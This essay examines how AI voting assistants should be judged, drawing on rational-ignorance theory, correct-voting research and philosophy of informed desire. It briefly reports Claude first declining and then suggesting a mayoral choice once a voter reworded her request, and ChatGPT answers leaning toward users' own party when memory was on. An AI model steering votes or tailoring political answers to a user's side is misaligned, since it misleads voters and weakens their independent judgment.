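# What standard of a well-informed voter should AI assistance be judged by?

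## What has to be settled before an assistant's effect on voters can be judged?

An AI voting assistant is a program that answers voters' questions about an election in ordinary language. Most users turn to a general chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, though researchers have also built guides that draw only on vetted election documents. Whether such help is good for democracy depends on how much voters need to know and what the knowledge is for. Political scientists and philosophers were debating both questions before AI assistants existed.

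Ruth, a hypothetical voter in an American county of 300,000 people, has a four-page ballot. She decided weeks ago how to vote for governor and Senate. The ballot also lists two candidates for a school board seat, neither of whom she has heard of, and Measure C, which would let the county borrow $40 million to replace water pipes and repay the debt from property taxes. She uploads a photo of the ballot to a chatbot and asks who the candidates are, what the measure does and how she should vote. The chatbot gives her a paragraph on each candidate and a summary of the measure. After she adds that she cares about reading scores and her tax bill, she also gets a comment that one of the candidates seems closer to her views on schools. Ten minutes later she has filled in her ballot.

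Ruth is invented, but many real voters had evenings like hers in 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, describes Mia Taylor of Los Angeles, who sent Claude a picture of her ballot and asked whom to vote for. Claude refused at first, but when she asked instead for links to progressive groups and for strategic options, it gave her voter guides, a description of each race and a suggestion to back the incumbent mayor. Robert Siebelink, elsewhere in California, had 61 candidates for governor to choose from and used Claude to complete his whole ballot in under half an hour.

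### Who asked, and for what

The best single figure on how many Americans use chatbots for election information comes from Pew Research Center. It surveyed 5,273 American adults between 12 and 18 October 2026, about two weeks before the midterm elections, and found that 8 percent were using chatbots for information about those elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). That is a little over 20 million people, though about half of all adults now use chatbots for some purpose.

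Most of the 8 percent wanted facts. According to Fingerlakes1.com's *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news summary of the same survey, 76 percent of them looked for candidates' positions, 71 percent checked claims they had seen elsewhere, and 65 percent looked into candidates' lives and careers. Forty percent wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, and the same share wanted help with registration, polling places or voting by mail. These percentages come from only 427 respondents, so each has a margin of error of nearly six points. Those who wanted help choosing make up about 3 percent of all U.S. adults.

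Some requests fall between looking up a fact and asking for a recommendation. Voters interviewed for NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) had asked for tables comparing candidates for governor and for help with down-ballot races, the lesser contests that get little news coverage.

An AI assistant's answers can lean towards a party without recommending a candidate. In the last days of the campaign, researchers at Princeton University had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask ChatGPT the same questions from their own accounts, including whom to vote for in the Senate race given the issue they cared about most. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) counts an outright recommendation in 2 of the 576 answers to that question. But when ChatGPT could draw on its memory of a user's earlier conversations, its answers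 across all the political questions leaned towards that user's party by about a tenth of a standard deviation, as rated by two AI models that did not know which answers used memory. The effect is small and the analysis is preliminary.

Other surveys produce higher figures than Pew's, mostly because their questions are looser. The Algorithms+Elections Project gives a range of 8 to 40 percent, depending on the wording. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports a May poll of 1,892 registered voters in which 15 percent thought they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68 percent for news articles and 62 percent for Google Search. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults in April, found that 56 percent never used chatbots to learn about politics, so over 40 percent might do so now and then. In the same survey,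 63 percent were uncomfortable with using one to help pick a candidate.

Pew's 8 percent deserves the most weight because it rests on a random sample and a narrow question, but the true figure is probably higher. Pew finished its interviews before the last two weeks of the campaign, when many people first look at a ballot. Also, people who read the AI-written summary above a page of search results may not think of that as using a chatbot. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found in February that 60 percent of adults read such summaries.

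### Why voters know so little

Ruth knows nothing about the school board race, which is what an economist would expect. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs argued that a voter who weighs the effort of learning against its benefits will ignore most political information, because one vote rarely decides an election. This is called rational ignorance.

The expected value to Ruth of an evening of study is q × p × B, where q is the amount by which study would raise her chance of picking the better candidate, p is the chance that her vote decides the race, and B is the value to her of the better candidate winning. Under generous assumptions, the better board member is worth $10,000 to her, her vote has one chance in 100,000 of being decisive, and study would raise her chance of choosing well from 50 to 80 percent. The evening is then worth 0.3 × 1/100,000 × $10,000, or three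 cents.

That sum leaves some things out. Ruth may vote from a sense of duty or enjoy politics, so she may value the reading whether or not it affects the result. Rikki Powers, a Baltimore voter in The Philadelphia Inquirer's article, recalled spending probably 20 hours on research the last time he voted, which no private return that depends on p can explain. Ruth may also count her neighbours' gains. If the better board member is worth $100 to each of the county's 300,000 residents, the same evening is worth $90 to the county as a whole, and looks more like a fair use of her time. Still, the private sum is a reasonable guess at the incentive most people face, and the facts may be getting harder to find. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a summer poll of 1,036 adults, 37 percent said it was easy to find factual information about the midterm candidates and their positions, down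 from 45 percent before the 2024 election.

A chatbot reduces the time it takes to study but doesn't change p. Powers used Claude to cut his study time from 20 hours to one. Downs's reasoning therefore predicts that people will use an assistant that saves them time, but that few will check its answers carefully, since checking is also study and is worth the same few cents. Powers did follow some of the links. Chris Johnson of Atlanta, who had asked ChatGPT to find him the most libertarian candidate in a Georgia primary, said afterwards that using it had felt easier but that he was not sure everything was correct.

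European voters were using voting advice applications well before chatbots. These are online questionnaires that match a user's policy answers to parties or candidates. The user marks each statement on a list ("the state should build more nuclear power stations") as agree, disagree or neutral. The designers already have the parties' positions on the same statements, either from the parties themselves or from their manifestos. The program compares the two sets of answers and ranks the parties. A simple scoring rule gives two points for an identical answer, one when only one side is neutral, and none for opposite answers. A voter who scores 2, 2, 1 and 0 against a party on four statements has 5 points out of a possible 8, a match of about 63 percent. Voters consulted the Dutch application 4.7 million times in 2006 and Germany's Wahl-O-Mat 6.7 million times in 2009.

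The scoring rule defines a good result in advance as agreement on policy across the statements the designers picked. A different list can produce a different ranking, and critics doubt that any such tool can be neutral, but anyone can inspect the list and every user gets the same one. Ruth has no such list to inspect. She mentioned reading scores and taxes in her own words, and she cannot see how the assistant weighed them in the paragraph it gave her.

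### Target and baseline

We can't judge whether an assistant helped a voter until two things are settled. The first is the target, which is the outcome the assistant is supposed to bring about in voters, such as knowledge or a vote that fits their values. The second is the baseline, which is what the same voter would have known or done without the assistant.

Once both are settled, the assistant's effect is how well the voter does on the target with the assistant minus how well she would have done without it. The assistant's shortfall is the best possible result minus the result with the assistant. An assistant can have a large positive effect and still leave a large shortfall. Much of the disagreement over chatbots and elections comes from one side reporting shortfalls and the other reporting effects.

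Measure C shows how far the two can differ. Suppose an expert lists ten facts that bear on the measure, and the target is knowledge of those facts. The chatbot's summary gets six right, omits three and gets one wrong, giving the repayment period as 20 years instead of 30. Ruth believes all of it. The answer is poor when judged against perfect knowledge, because four of the ten facts are missing or false, and the false one concerns the tax bill she had said she cared about.

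But suppose that without the chatbot Ruth would have read the title on the ballot, picked up two of the ten facts (the purpose and the amount) and guessed. Then the summary has given her four more true beliefs and one false one, and most people would call that an improvement. Or suppose she would have read the county's printed voter guide and come away with eight facts right and none wrong. Then the chatbot has left her with two fewer true beliefs and one false one. The summary is the same in each case, but whether it helped Ruth depends on what she would have done without it, and checking the summary can't reveal that.

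Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University who studies AI and persuasion, told the Times, "It is important to think about what is the alternative." He added that few voters would otherwise spend hours in the county clerk's office. The alternative differs from person to person. Powers gave up 20 hours of his own research, while Siebelink had felt overwhelmed before he started. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* points out that the people with the least political knowledge are also the least likely to use a voter guide, so we can't assume that a chatbot replaces one.

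Changing the target can also reverse a verdict, even if the baseline stays the same. Suppose Ruth would otherwise have guessed, and the target is now a vote that fits her values. If she would support the pipes whether the debt lasts 20 years or 30, the chatbot's mistake does no harm. If 30 years would have turned her against the measure, the mistake has led her to vote against her values, and the six correct facts don't make up for it.

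Users' own reports tend to include only one of the two terms. Siebelink called his half hour with Claude "the most informed voting that I have ever done." His baseline is every earlier election he voted in, but he might have meant that he knew more, chose better or felt surer. The survey evidence has the same gap. In the February survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 58 percent of chatbot users said that chatbots help how informed they are and 10 percent said that they hurt. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on behaviour at Johns Hopkins University, warned NPR that a chatbot may feed a voter's existing leanings, "so you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world."

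There are five main candidates for the target. The first and simplest is factual knowledge, which means Ruth should be able to answer more questions about Measure C correctly after the conversation. The second is a correct vote, which the political scientists Richard Lau and David Redlawsk define as the vote she would cast, given her own values, if she had full information about the choices. The third is competent use of shortcuts. Here she needs to remember less, and only has to tell which cues, such as a party label or a teachers' union endorsement, can safely stand in for the details. The fourth is a sound process for reaching her decision, including whether she weighed reasons on both sides and whether anyone manipulated her. The fifth is an electorate that chooses better, which is judged by comparing the county's verdict on Measure C with the verdict it would have returned if nobody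 there had used an assistant.

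## What is a correct vote, and how often do people cast one?

If the standard is a correct vote, Ruth does better with a lucky guess than with a mistaken choice after an evening of reading, because how much she knows doesn't count.

In *Voting Correctly*, Lau and Redlawsk (1997) offered the standard as a realistic replacement for the citizen of classic democratic theory, who follows politics closely, takes part in it and knows a good deal about it. Lau and Redlawsk (2001) remarked that few people are like that, yet democracy seems to work tolerably well. They suggested that citizens do their duty if they vote correctly most of the time.

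A vote is correct if it is the one the voter would have cast with full information, so two neighbours who want different things can vote for opposing candidates and both vote correctly. A voter can also vote correctly without full information, for example by following a friend's advice or a party label.

The standard also gives a reason not to judge a democracy by its turnout. *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections* (Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk, 2008) argues that votes mean little unless they reflect what voters want. In countries where voting is compulsory, a citizen who picks a name at random to avoid a fine raises turnout but expresses no preference. A country where half the people vote could therefore have a healthier democracy than one where 90 percent do.

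Philosophers question whether the choice a voter would make with full information should count for more than the choice the voter actually makes. Researchers have a more practical problem. They can't observe how people would vote with full information, because nobody has it. Lau and Redlawsk estimate that vote either by showing people all the information and asking them again, or by calculating it from survey answers.

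### Showing voters everything and asking again

*Toward a Procedurally Plausible Model of the Vote Choice* (Redlawsk and Lau, 2005) describes the mock presidential campaigns that Lau and Redlawsk ran on a computer. Participants registered as Democrats or Republicans. They then voted in a primary with six candidates, four from one party and two from the other, and usually in a general election between the two nominees. Boxes with information about the candidates scrolled down the screen, and participants clicked on the ones they wanted to read. Items that are common in real campaigns came up more often, and a box that scrolled away might never come back. A political advertisement took over the screen at regular intervals.

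Participants had access to 45 items about each of the six candidates and another 74 endorsements and poll results, 344 in all. The primary lasted about 20 minutes, so anyone who tried to read everything would have had three and a half seconds per item. The participants were eligible voters from central New Jersey who were not attending college, and 595 of them voted in the primaries of four experiments.

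In the first two experiments, participants did a second task after the primary. According to a Rutgers University profile of Lau, each participant received briefing books on two candidates, the one they had voted for and one other. If four candidates had been running, the computer picked a rival whose views were close to those of the participant's choice. The researchers encouraged participants to switch, without embarrassment, if the extra information had changed their minds. A vote counted as correct if the participant stayed with their original candidate.

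About two-thirds of the participants in the 1997 paper voted correctly by this test. Lau and Redlawsk (2012), in a book chapter also called *Voting Correctly*, put the figure at 70 percent. They consider this test easier to defend than the other one because the voters themselves decide whether they voted correctly.

The figure is still rough. People don't like to admit a mistake, even with encouragement, so some may have stayed with a candidate they no longer preferred. Others who stayed might have preferred a third candidate whose briefing book they never saw. Both problems would make the rate of correct voting look too high. But comparing two candidates who agree on most things makes the test harder, since voters can easily pick the wrong one and lose little when they do.

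### Calculating a correct vote from a survey

Nobody can hand briefing books to a whole electorate, so Lau and Redlawsk also devised a way to calculate each person's correct vote, which they call "normative naive". The measure is naive because it accepts the voter's preferences as they are, and normative because it uses an outside judgement of where the candidates stand and judges every candidate on anything the voter considers about one of them.

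The researchers applied both methods to the same people in the mock campaigns. The results correlated at about 0.61, and the methods agreed in just over 74 percent of cases. That is enough agreement for comparing groups of voters, but the calculation is a weak basis for telling any one person that she voted wrongly.

For real elections, Lau and colleagues use the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of voters. They need data on what each voter wants, where the candidates stand, and how much the voter cares about each consideration.

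The researchers measure what a voter wants by her party identification (how strongly she thinks of herself as a Democrat or a Republican), her position on every policy issue for which voters are also asked where the candidates stand, and the social groups she feels close to, from a list of about 16. They also include the candidates' personal traits and the incumbent president's performance.

To find out where the candidates stand, the researchers score respondents on the survey's factual questions about politics, treat those above the median as experts, and average where the experts place each candidate. If the experts' average for a candidate is 5.5 on a seven-point scale, the researchers take that as the candidate's position, whatever the voter believes. If experts who feel close to a social group tend to vote for one candidate, the researchers count that candidate as better for the group.

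Each comparison between voter and candidate becomes a score from −1 to +1. On policy questions, the score is positive if both are on the same side of the midpoint, and it grows as either moves further from it. For example, on a scale with its midpoint at 4, a voter at 6 and a candidate at 5.5 are 2 and 1.5 points above the midpoint. Multiplying these distances gives 3, and dividing by the largest possible product, 9, gives a score of +0.33. A candidate at 2.5 would score −0.33. The researchers also tried using the plain distance between voter and candidate, which made no notable difference.

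The weights run from 0 to 1. Surveys seldom ask voters how much they care about each consideration, so the researchers infer it from how many of the questions voters answer. A policy question gets a weight of 0 if the voter has no opinion on it and 0.5 if she has one but can't say where any candidate stands. The weight rises to 1 if she can say where they all stand. Party identification always gets a weight of 1.

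A candidate's total is then

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is the candidate's score on one consideration and each w is the voter's weight for it. Another version divides S by n to get an average. The candidate with the highest result is the correct choice.

Suppose that in another year Ruth is choosing between two candidates for mayor, A and B. She cares most about housing and half as much about policing. She also identifies strongly with A's party, and this example gives that identification a weight of 0.8.

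| Consideration | Ruth's weight | A's score | A, weighted | B's score | B, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 1 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Policing | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Party | 0.8 | +1 | +0.8 | −1 | −0.8 |
| Total | | | +0.8 | | −0.1 |

A is the correct choice by a wide margin, even though B is closer to Ruth on both housing and policing. With the weight of 1 that Lau and colleagues always give to party, A leads by 1.0 to −0.3. Without party, B would be the correct choice, by 0.7 to 0. If Ruth only leaned towards A's party, her party score would be about a third instead of 1, and B would narrowly win, by 0.37 to 0.33.

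Averaging the scores instead of adding them doesn't change how A and B rank, because each has three scores. It can change the ranking when one candidate has fewer scores. An independent with a single weighted score of +0.5 would have a lower total than A (0.5 against 0.8) but a higher average (0.5 against 0.27). Lau and colleagues found that the versions using averages picked third-party candidates more often.

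They compared four versions, weighted or unweighted and using totals or averages, and checked how well each predicted the warmth that voters said they felt towards each candidate. All four did about equally well, with correlations of 0.45 or 0.46. A statistical model whose weights were fitted to predict warmth as well as possible reached 0.62.

### How often American voters choose correctly

By this calculation, an average of 75.1 percent of voters chose correctly in the nine presidential elections from 1972 to 2004, ranging from a low of just under 51 percent in 1980 to a high of just over 85 percent in 2004.

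Lau and colleagues say that readers may find the average surprisingly high or depressingly low. It can be compared with guessing. In a race between two candidates, a coin toss gives a correct vote half the time, so 75 percent is halfway between guessing and perfection. The 1980 result looks dismal by that comparison, but that was a three-way race, in which the independent John Anderson ran against Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan. 1980 and 1992 were also the only elections in which any of the four versions differed by more than two points from their average. Some of the "incorrect" votes in 1980 probably came from people whom the formula matched with Anderson but who never seriously considered him.

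The figures also leave out everyone who didn't vote. Turnout in the nine elections averaged about 55 percent, so only about two in five people who could have voted cast a correct vote.

Incorrect votes don't cancel out, either. Lau and colleagues estimate that if everyone had voted correctly between 1980 and 2004, Democratic candidates would have won about 6 percent more of the national vote on average, and Republicans about 8 percent less. Either change is larger than George W. Bush's margin in 2000 or 2004. They don't conclude that incorrect votes changed who won, because these were less common in closely fought states. The consistent Republican advantage could mean that Republican campaigns were better at winning over people who disagreed with them, or that the formula misses something that drew voters to Republicans.

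Later estimates are a little higher. *Revisiting Social Networks and Correct Voting* (Butters and Sokhey 2021) lists Lau's figures as 81 percent for 2004, 85 percent for 2008 and 83 percent for 2012. The 2004 figure is about four points lower than the one in the 2008 paper, which shows roughly how much an estimate can change when researchers redo it. Butters and Sokhey's own calculations, from different surveys, range from 80 to 86 percent, with 84 percent for 2016. *ANES Correct Voting* (Lau 2024) extends the data to 2020, and *CCES Correct Voting Files* (Lau 2024) applies the measure to a second survey for 2012, 2016 and 2020.

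Americans hear most about presidential elections, but Ruth wanted help with much smaller contests. Lau and colleagues expect fewer correct votes for lower offices because the campaigns are less intense, but they had no data to test this. Lau's *Vita* (2025) lists a study of House elections as in preparation. If about a quarter of voters choose incorrectly in presidential elections, an assistant could raise the rate of correct voting there by at most about 25 points. There is probably more room for improvement in elections for lower offices.

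### Who votes correctly

Lau and colleagues also studied what predicts a correct vote among 5,865 people who voted in the five elections from 1988 to 2004. The table shows how much the chance of a correct vote changes when one factor goes from its lowest to highest value and the others stay at typical levels.

| Factor | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Candidates differ on the policies the voter has views on | +24 |
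| Strength of party identification | +22 |
| Political knowledge | +20 |
| Intensity of the presidential campaign in the voter's state | +12 |
| Candidates are ideologically distinct | +12 |
| Voter cares who wins | +11 |
| Education | +10 |
| Number of statewide propositions on the ballot | −11 |
| Serious third candidate | −12 |

Knowledge, motivation and party identification are all correlated with correct voting, though the correlation with party identification is much stronger among knowledgeable voters. But people who know a lot about politics also differ from other people in many other ways, so a chatbot that taught someone the same facts in ten minutes might raise her chance of a correct vote by much less than 20 points.

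The estimated effects of third candidates and ideological distance are less certain than they look, because they depend on comparing only five elections. Only the 1992 and 1996 elections had a serious third candidate. Both times it was Ross Perot, and both times Bill Clinton won. We can't separate Perot's effect from anything else that distinguished those two elections from the other three.

Lau and colleagues call the estimate for propositions the one finding that doesn't hold up when they measure things differently, though it would matter to anyone with a ballot as long as Ruth's. In the same model, education stopped helping in states with very long lists of propositions, where the most educated voters were 45 points less likely than the least educated to choose correctly for president. The researchers suspect that educated voters tried to make sense of every question and became overwhelmed.

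The mock campaigns also showed that looking up more information can make a correct vote less likely. Redlawsk and Lau sorted participants by how they had searched. Reading a great deal and looking up the same things about every candidate, as a textbook rational chooser would, was usually the least effective way to reach a correct vote. A correct vote is the one a person would cast with full information, but people who try to collect all of it may end up with more than they can use.

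Evidence from people who change their minds is more encouraging. *Do Volatile Voters Vote Less Correctly?*, a study of vote switching in American elections, finds that switchers vote correctly less often than steady voters, but that they switch from the incorrect party to the correct one more often than the reverse. People who followed the campaign closely were more likely to switch to the correct party. This is stronger evidence than the table that information improves votes, though people who follow campaigns closely are still a self-selected group.

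In the surveys that Butters and Sokhey used, people who talked politics with supporters of other candidates were less likely to vote correctly. The result held in 2004, 2012 and 2016, and narrowly missed statistical significance in 2008. Most accounts of a sound process include hearing the other side, so the goals of a sound process and a correct vote may conflict. But part of the result could come from the formula for scoring votes. A Democrat with Republican friends is more likely to vote Republican, and the formula counts her party as a reason against that vote. Three of the four surveys had no questions about the candidates' issue positions or personal traits, so party counted for more than usual.

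Goubin, Lau and colleagues (2025) find in *The Role of Education in Political Information Processing and Correct Voting* that more educated voters are more likely to vote correctly, partly because they are more sophisticated about politics. The researchers expect this inequality to last. If they are right, more educated people get better representation from their votes even when everyone turns out. An AI assistant that helped only politically sophisticated voters would widen this gap.

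Outside the United States, the political system seems to matter more than the voter. *Correct Voting Across Thirty-Three Democracies* (Lau, Patel and colleagues, 2013) applied a shorter version of the measure to 69 elections. Voters' sophistication, experience and motivation all predicted a correct vote, but several features of the political system predicted it better. People voted correctly less often when more parties were running and when the system encouraged them to vote for individual candidates. They voted correctly more often when the parties were further apart, when it was clearer who was responsible for government policy, and when they had more access to the media. Part of the effect of extra parties is arithmetic, since a random guess is right half the time with two parties and a fifth of the time with five.

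News habits may matter as well. Hooghe and Stiers studied Belgium's June 2024 elections using a related measure, whether people voted for a party that shared their ideology. People who avoided the news were less likely to do so, especially those who knew little about politics.

### Problems with the measurement

The definition refers to a voter's own priorities, but the surveys measure these badly. Someone who votes on abortion alone but answers every other question gets a weight of 1 on everything. Lau and colleagues admit that the weights are hardly worth the effort, because equal weights work almost as well. Equal weights are convenient for estimating how a whole electorate did, but a single-issue voter's correct vote might be quite different with the right weights. An assistant could do better because it can ask voters what matters to them. Ruth told hers that she cared about reading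 scores and her tax bill, which is more than the survey would have recorded.

Party identification is the most disputed ingredient. In Ruth's choice of mayor, it overrode her views on both housing and policing. Whether it should depends on what her party loyalty reflects. Leaving it out would discard good evidence of what she wants if it sums up many views that a survey doesn't cover, but if it is a habit from childhood, full information might change it. Redlawsk and Lau describe a type of voter who picks up a party in childhood without considering the alternatives, and they say that this tie often persists after the facts behind it have changed.

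They always give party full weight because of its "preeminent theoretical status" in the study of American voting. Lau, Patel and colleagues acknowledge that political scientists disagree about whether party identification belongs in a model of the vote in other countries. They kept it because most recent work includes it and their surveys offered few alternatives, and left the question for future research.

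This matters more in some versions of the measure than in others. Party is only one of many components in the full American measure, so it rarely has as much influence as it did on Ruth's choice of mayor. The version for 33 democracies has only three components. Lau, Patel and colleagues think this shorter version overstates how often people vote correctly, because it covers only the prominent considerations that most voters get right. Butters and Sokhey's estimates may have the same problem, since they also come from incomplete sets of questions.

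Party identification also makes the table of predictors harder to interpret. Strong partisans nearly always vote for their own party, and the formula counts party identification in favor of that party's candidate, so the formula itself produces some of the 22 points. Dusso (2015), in *Partisan and economic cues fail to help low-information voters*, instead measured whether people's candidates represented the policies that were best for them. By that measure, strong partisans who knew little about the candidates' positions were much more likely to choose the wrong candidate. It would help if researchers routinely reported the rate of correct voting with and without party identification in the formula.

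The experts are the half of the respondents who did better on the survey's factual questions, which is a low bar in a country where most people know little about politics. Lau and colleagues call the experts' average placements of the candidates "semi-objective" and argue that they are still better than relying on each voter's own idea of where the candidates stand. That seems right for presidential candidates, whose main positions are well known. Averaging also removes many individual mistakes, though not those that most of the experts share.

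Using these experts also exaggerates the benefit of knowledge. The links between candidates and social groups come from the experts' own votes, so experts are bound to look somewhat more correct than everyone else. And the method doesn't work for a race like Ruth's school board election. Most of the better-informed half of her county has probably never heard of the two candidates either, so averaging their guesses wouldn't show where the candidates stand.

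Strategic voting poses a different difficulty because the voter may know exactly what she is doing. If she supports a third candidate but votes for the front-runner she dislikes less, her vote looks incorrect under the formula. Mia Taylor was thinking about this kind of vote when she asked Claude for strategic options. Lau and colleagues agree that such a vote can express someone's true preferences and that surveys can't easily distinguish it from a mistake. They reply that their original conclusions about correct voting hold when they replace the vote with the candidate the voter likes best, a measure they use because nobody has a strategic reason to misstate whom they like. This supports their findings about what is associated with correct voting, but it doesn't show how many of the incorrect votes in a three-way race were strategic.

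A candidate's character or record can also count toward a correct vote, because voters' own values decide what matters. Some critics might object that a well-informed vote should be about policy. Redlawsk and Lau answer that rationality doesn't dictate what people should value, so judging candidates by their personalities is as rational as judging them by their policies. An assistant that compares only policies will therefore sometimes point people to the wrong candidate.

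The way the formula handles character is harder to defend. It reasonably assumes that everyone wants an honest and competent president, but then treats the experts' average rating as the truth about how honest and competent each candidate is. If half the experts think the president is honest and the other half think the president is a liar, the average is a middling rating that hardly any of them would give. Voters' disagreements about a president's character are often about facts that full information might settle but a survey average can't.

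Lau, Patel and colleagues don't count private favours offered in return for a vote, such as a government job or a food basket, as reasons for choosing a candidate. They argue that these bargains usually carry a threat to withdraw the benefit, so the vote may not be what the person would have chosen freely. That argument applies to a voter who is afraid of losing her job, but not to one who knows everything about both candidates, faces no threat and would still rather have the food.

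## Does a fully informed self have authority over the actual voter?

Lau and Redlawsk call a vote incorrect if it differs from the one the voter would have cast with full information. This is a criticism of the vote only if she should have voted as she would have with full information. Suppose Ruth votes against Measure C but would have voted for it if she had known everything about it. She could reply that the vote was hers, and that an imaginary Ruth who has read every engineering report has no more say over it than her neighbour does.

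Philosophers have debated this question for decades, but mostly when asking what makes a person's life go well. Only some of their findings apply to elections.

### The informed self as adviser

A full-information account defines what is good for someone as what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who thought the better of two options was the one people prefer once they are fully acquainted with both. Henry Sidgwick added that the person should have "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting each thing would be like.

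In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt turned the idea into a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at the right moment, without anyone pressing values on him. Brandt counts the desires that survive this as rational. For example, a man might want to vote against a candidate because she reminds him of a teacher he hated. He would keep reminding himself that she isn't that teacher, and if his dislike faded, Brandt would call it irrational.

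Peter Railton's version, first published in 1986, makes the informed self an adviser. Railton (2003), in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, imagines giving a person, A, complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited imagination and faultless reasoning about how to get what he wants. We then ask this improved person, A+, what he would want A to want if he found himself in A's place. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller with an upset stomach who craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids instead.

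It matters that A+ advises A rather than simply choosing for himself. Ruth-Plus doesn't need a voter guide because she already knows what is in it, but she might well want Ruth to read one.

Even advice from a fully informed self can go wrong. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a blog post on Railton's essay, describes a man, A, whose strongest desire is to die if he ever becomes stupider than he was. His fully informed self, A+, would imagine being reduced to A's ordinary mind and so would want A to die, although A has lost nothing. The same problem arises in voting if a woman firmly believes that anyone who knows less than she does should stay home on election day. Her fully informed self would want her to stay home, because the actual woman knows less. The post's solution is to settle what the desire refers to before adding the information, so that "less than I do" means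 less than the actual woman knows. That seems to work, and it shows that the question "what would she choose if she knew everything?" needs careful wording to have a sensible answer.

Much of the appeal of these accounts is that they explain how people can be wrong about what they want without appealing to anyone else's values. Lonnie's mistake is about dehydration, and he would want it corrected for his own reasons. According to Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the intuition behind such views is that the standards for judging a person's life must not be completely alien to her own ends. This is attractive in politics, where people rarely agree on whose values to follow.

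Railton also gives a reason to expect more mistakes in voting than in choosing drinks. Lonnie happens to buy some 7-Up, feels better, and over several trips comes to want clear drinks when he is ill. Railton thinks such trial and error often brings people's wants closer to their interests, but less reliably when the results are indirect. Ruth gets hardly any feedback. New pipes last for decades, and she will never see what the county would have been like if the vote had gone the other way.

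David Enoch questions why anyone who bases a person's good on her desires should prefer the desires she would have if fully informed to the ones she has. In his comparison, which Sobel reports, we replace a watch's battery because there is a correct time for it to show. If the watch determined the time, the battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, giving Ruth better information seems to make sense only if what is good for her doesn't depend on what she wants.

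Sobel replies that the purpose of the information is to make Ruth's desire a response to the actual option. If she wants Measure C because she believes the county will repay the debt in 20 years, but it will take 30, she in a sense wants a different measure from the one on her ballot. This is a good answer for elections because the ballot offers her only the real measure, so a vote based on the imagined one can fail to get her what she wanted.

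### Can one mind take in every alternative?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had argued earlier that the approach was unworkable because some experiences depend on not having had others, so no one person can have them all. In one of his examples, an adviser has to compare all the first kisses you might have had. He must know what each would be like, but after the first few he can no longer experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone.

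Connie Rosati made a related argument about whole lives. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her paper, a life spent noticing and sharing other people's feelings gives a person different sensibilities from a life spent stubbornly ignoring them, so choosing between the two is unlike choosing between two flavours of ice cream. Someone who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that they had no settled personality left to prefer either.

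This problem arises in voting when a ballot measure would change how people live. A remote farming valley, for example, might hold a referendum on whether to allow a large mine. If the mine opens, the valley's children will grow up with wages, strangers and a cinema, and many will find the old life unbearable. If it doesn't, they will grow up attached to the quiet, with nothing to compare it to. A farmer can read every forecast and still not know what it is like to have grown up with the mine, and someone shaped by both upbringings might have no preference between them.

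Norlin answers that Rosati doesn't prove such an adviser impossible, and that her arguments apply only to accounts that require people to know everything about their options. An account that required them to know only what they are capable of knowing could avoid those arguments. According to Sobel, Bernard Williams had already required only that people have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that they imagine the options accurately. Sobel wrote in 2009 that accounts based on informed desires were still the most plausible available, though serious objections remained.

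The weaker requirement is enough for most of Ruth's ballot, because she can find out how long a loan runs without living two lives. The briefing books in Lau and Redlawsk's experiments didn't contain every experience, so the experiments compared a vote with a better-informed vote. The objection therefore applies to the word "full" in their definition, but not to their results. For some people in the valley, though, there may be no correct vote.

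### When the facts change what a voter wants

New information can also change what people care about. Carl, Ruth's neighbour, considers only his tax bill when he votes, and he opposes Measure C. Full information about the measure would include what it is like to have a child made ill by bad water. Even if Carl-Plus, having imagined this as vividly as Brandt wants, would support the measure, it isn't obvious that Carl's actual vote was a mistake.

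Rosati thinks that a person's fully informed self can lack authority as an adviser. In Norlin's summary, an adviser who fully grasps how other people feel has to empathise with them, and an actual person who has no empathy may not care what that adviser wants for him. Similarly, a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate recommends it.

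How far this counts against Railton depends on whether A+ may acquire new ultimate ends, meaning things he wants for their own sake. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* first assumed that he may not, since the procedure adds only facts and better reasoning about means. A commenter replied that learning many new facts might change someone's ultimate ends, and the author answered that Railton had told him much the same. But the new ends could then be absurd. If human psychology were different, learning every fact about snails might make people want to count blades of grass. The author holds that this desire would have no authority over anyone, because the facts about snails would cause it without giving a reason for it. The commenter suggested that a defender of Railton could accept this odd result, since we have little reason to think our minds work that way, and added that a fully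 informed person would know where the desire came from and might resist it.

A remark by Railton, quoted in the same discussion, suggests a better way to draw the line. He asks how learning about the Socratic life could engage a fool unless he already had some sentiment for the information to "recruit". If Carl has a granddaughter in the county and had never connected her with the pipes, learning that she drinks water from them recruits a concern he already has, and he would probably agree that he had missed something. If only a month of harrowing films could make him care about strangers' children, he may become a better man, but his earlier vote was not a mistake by the values he held at the time.

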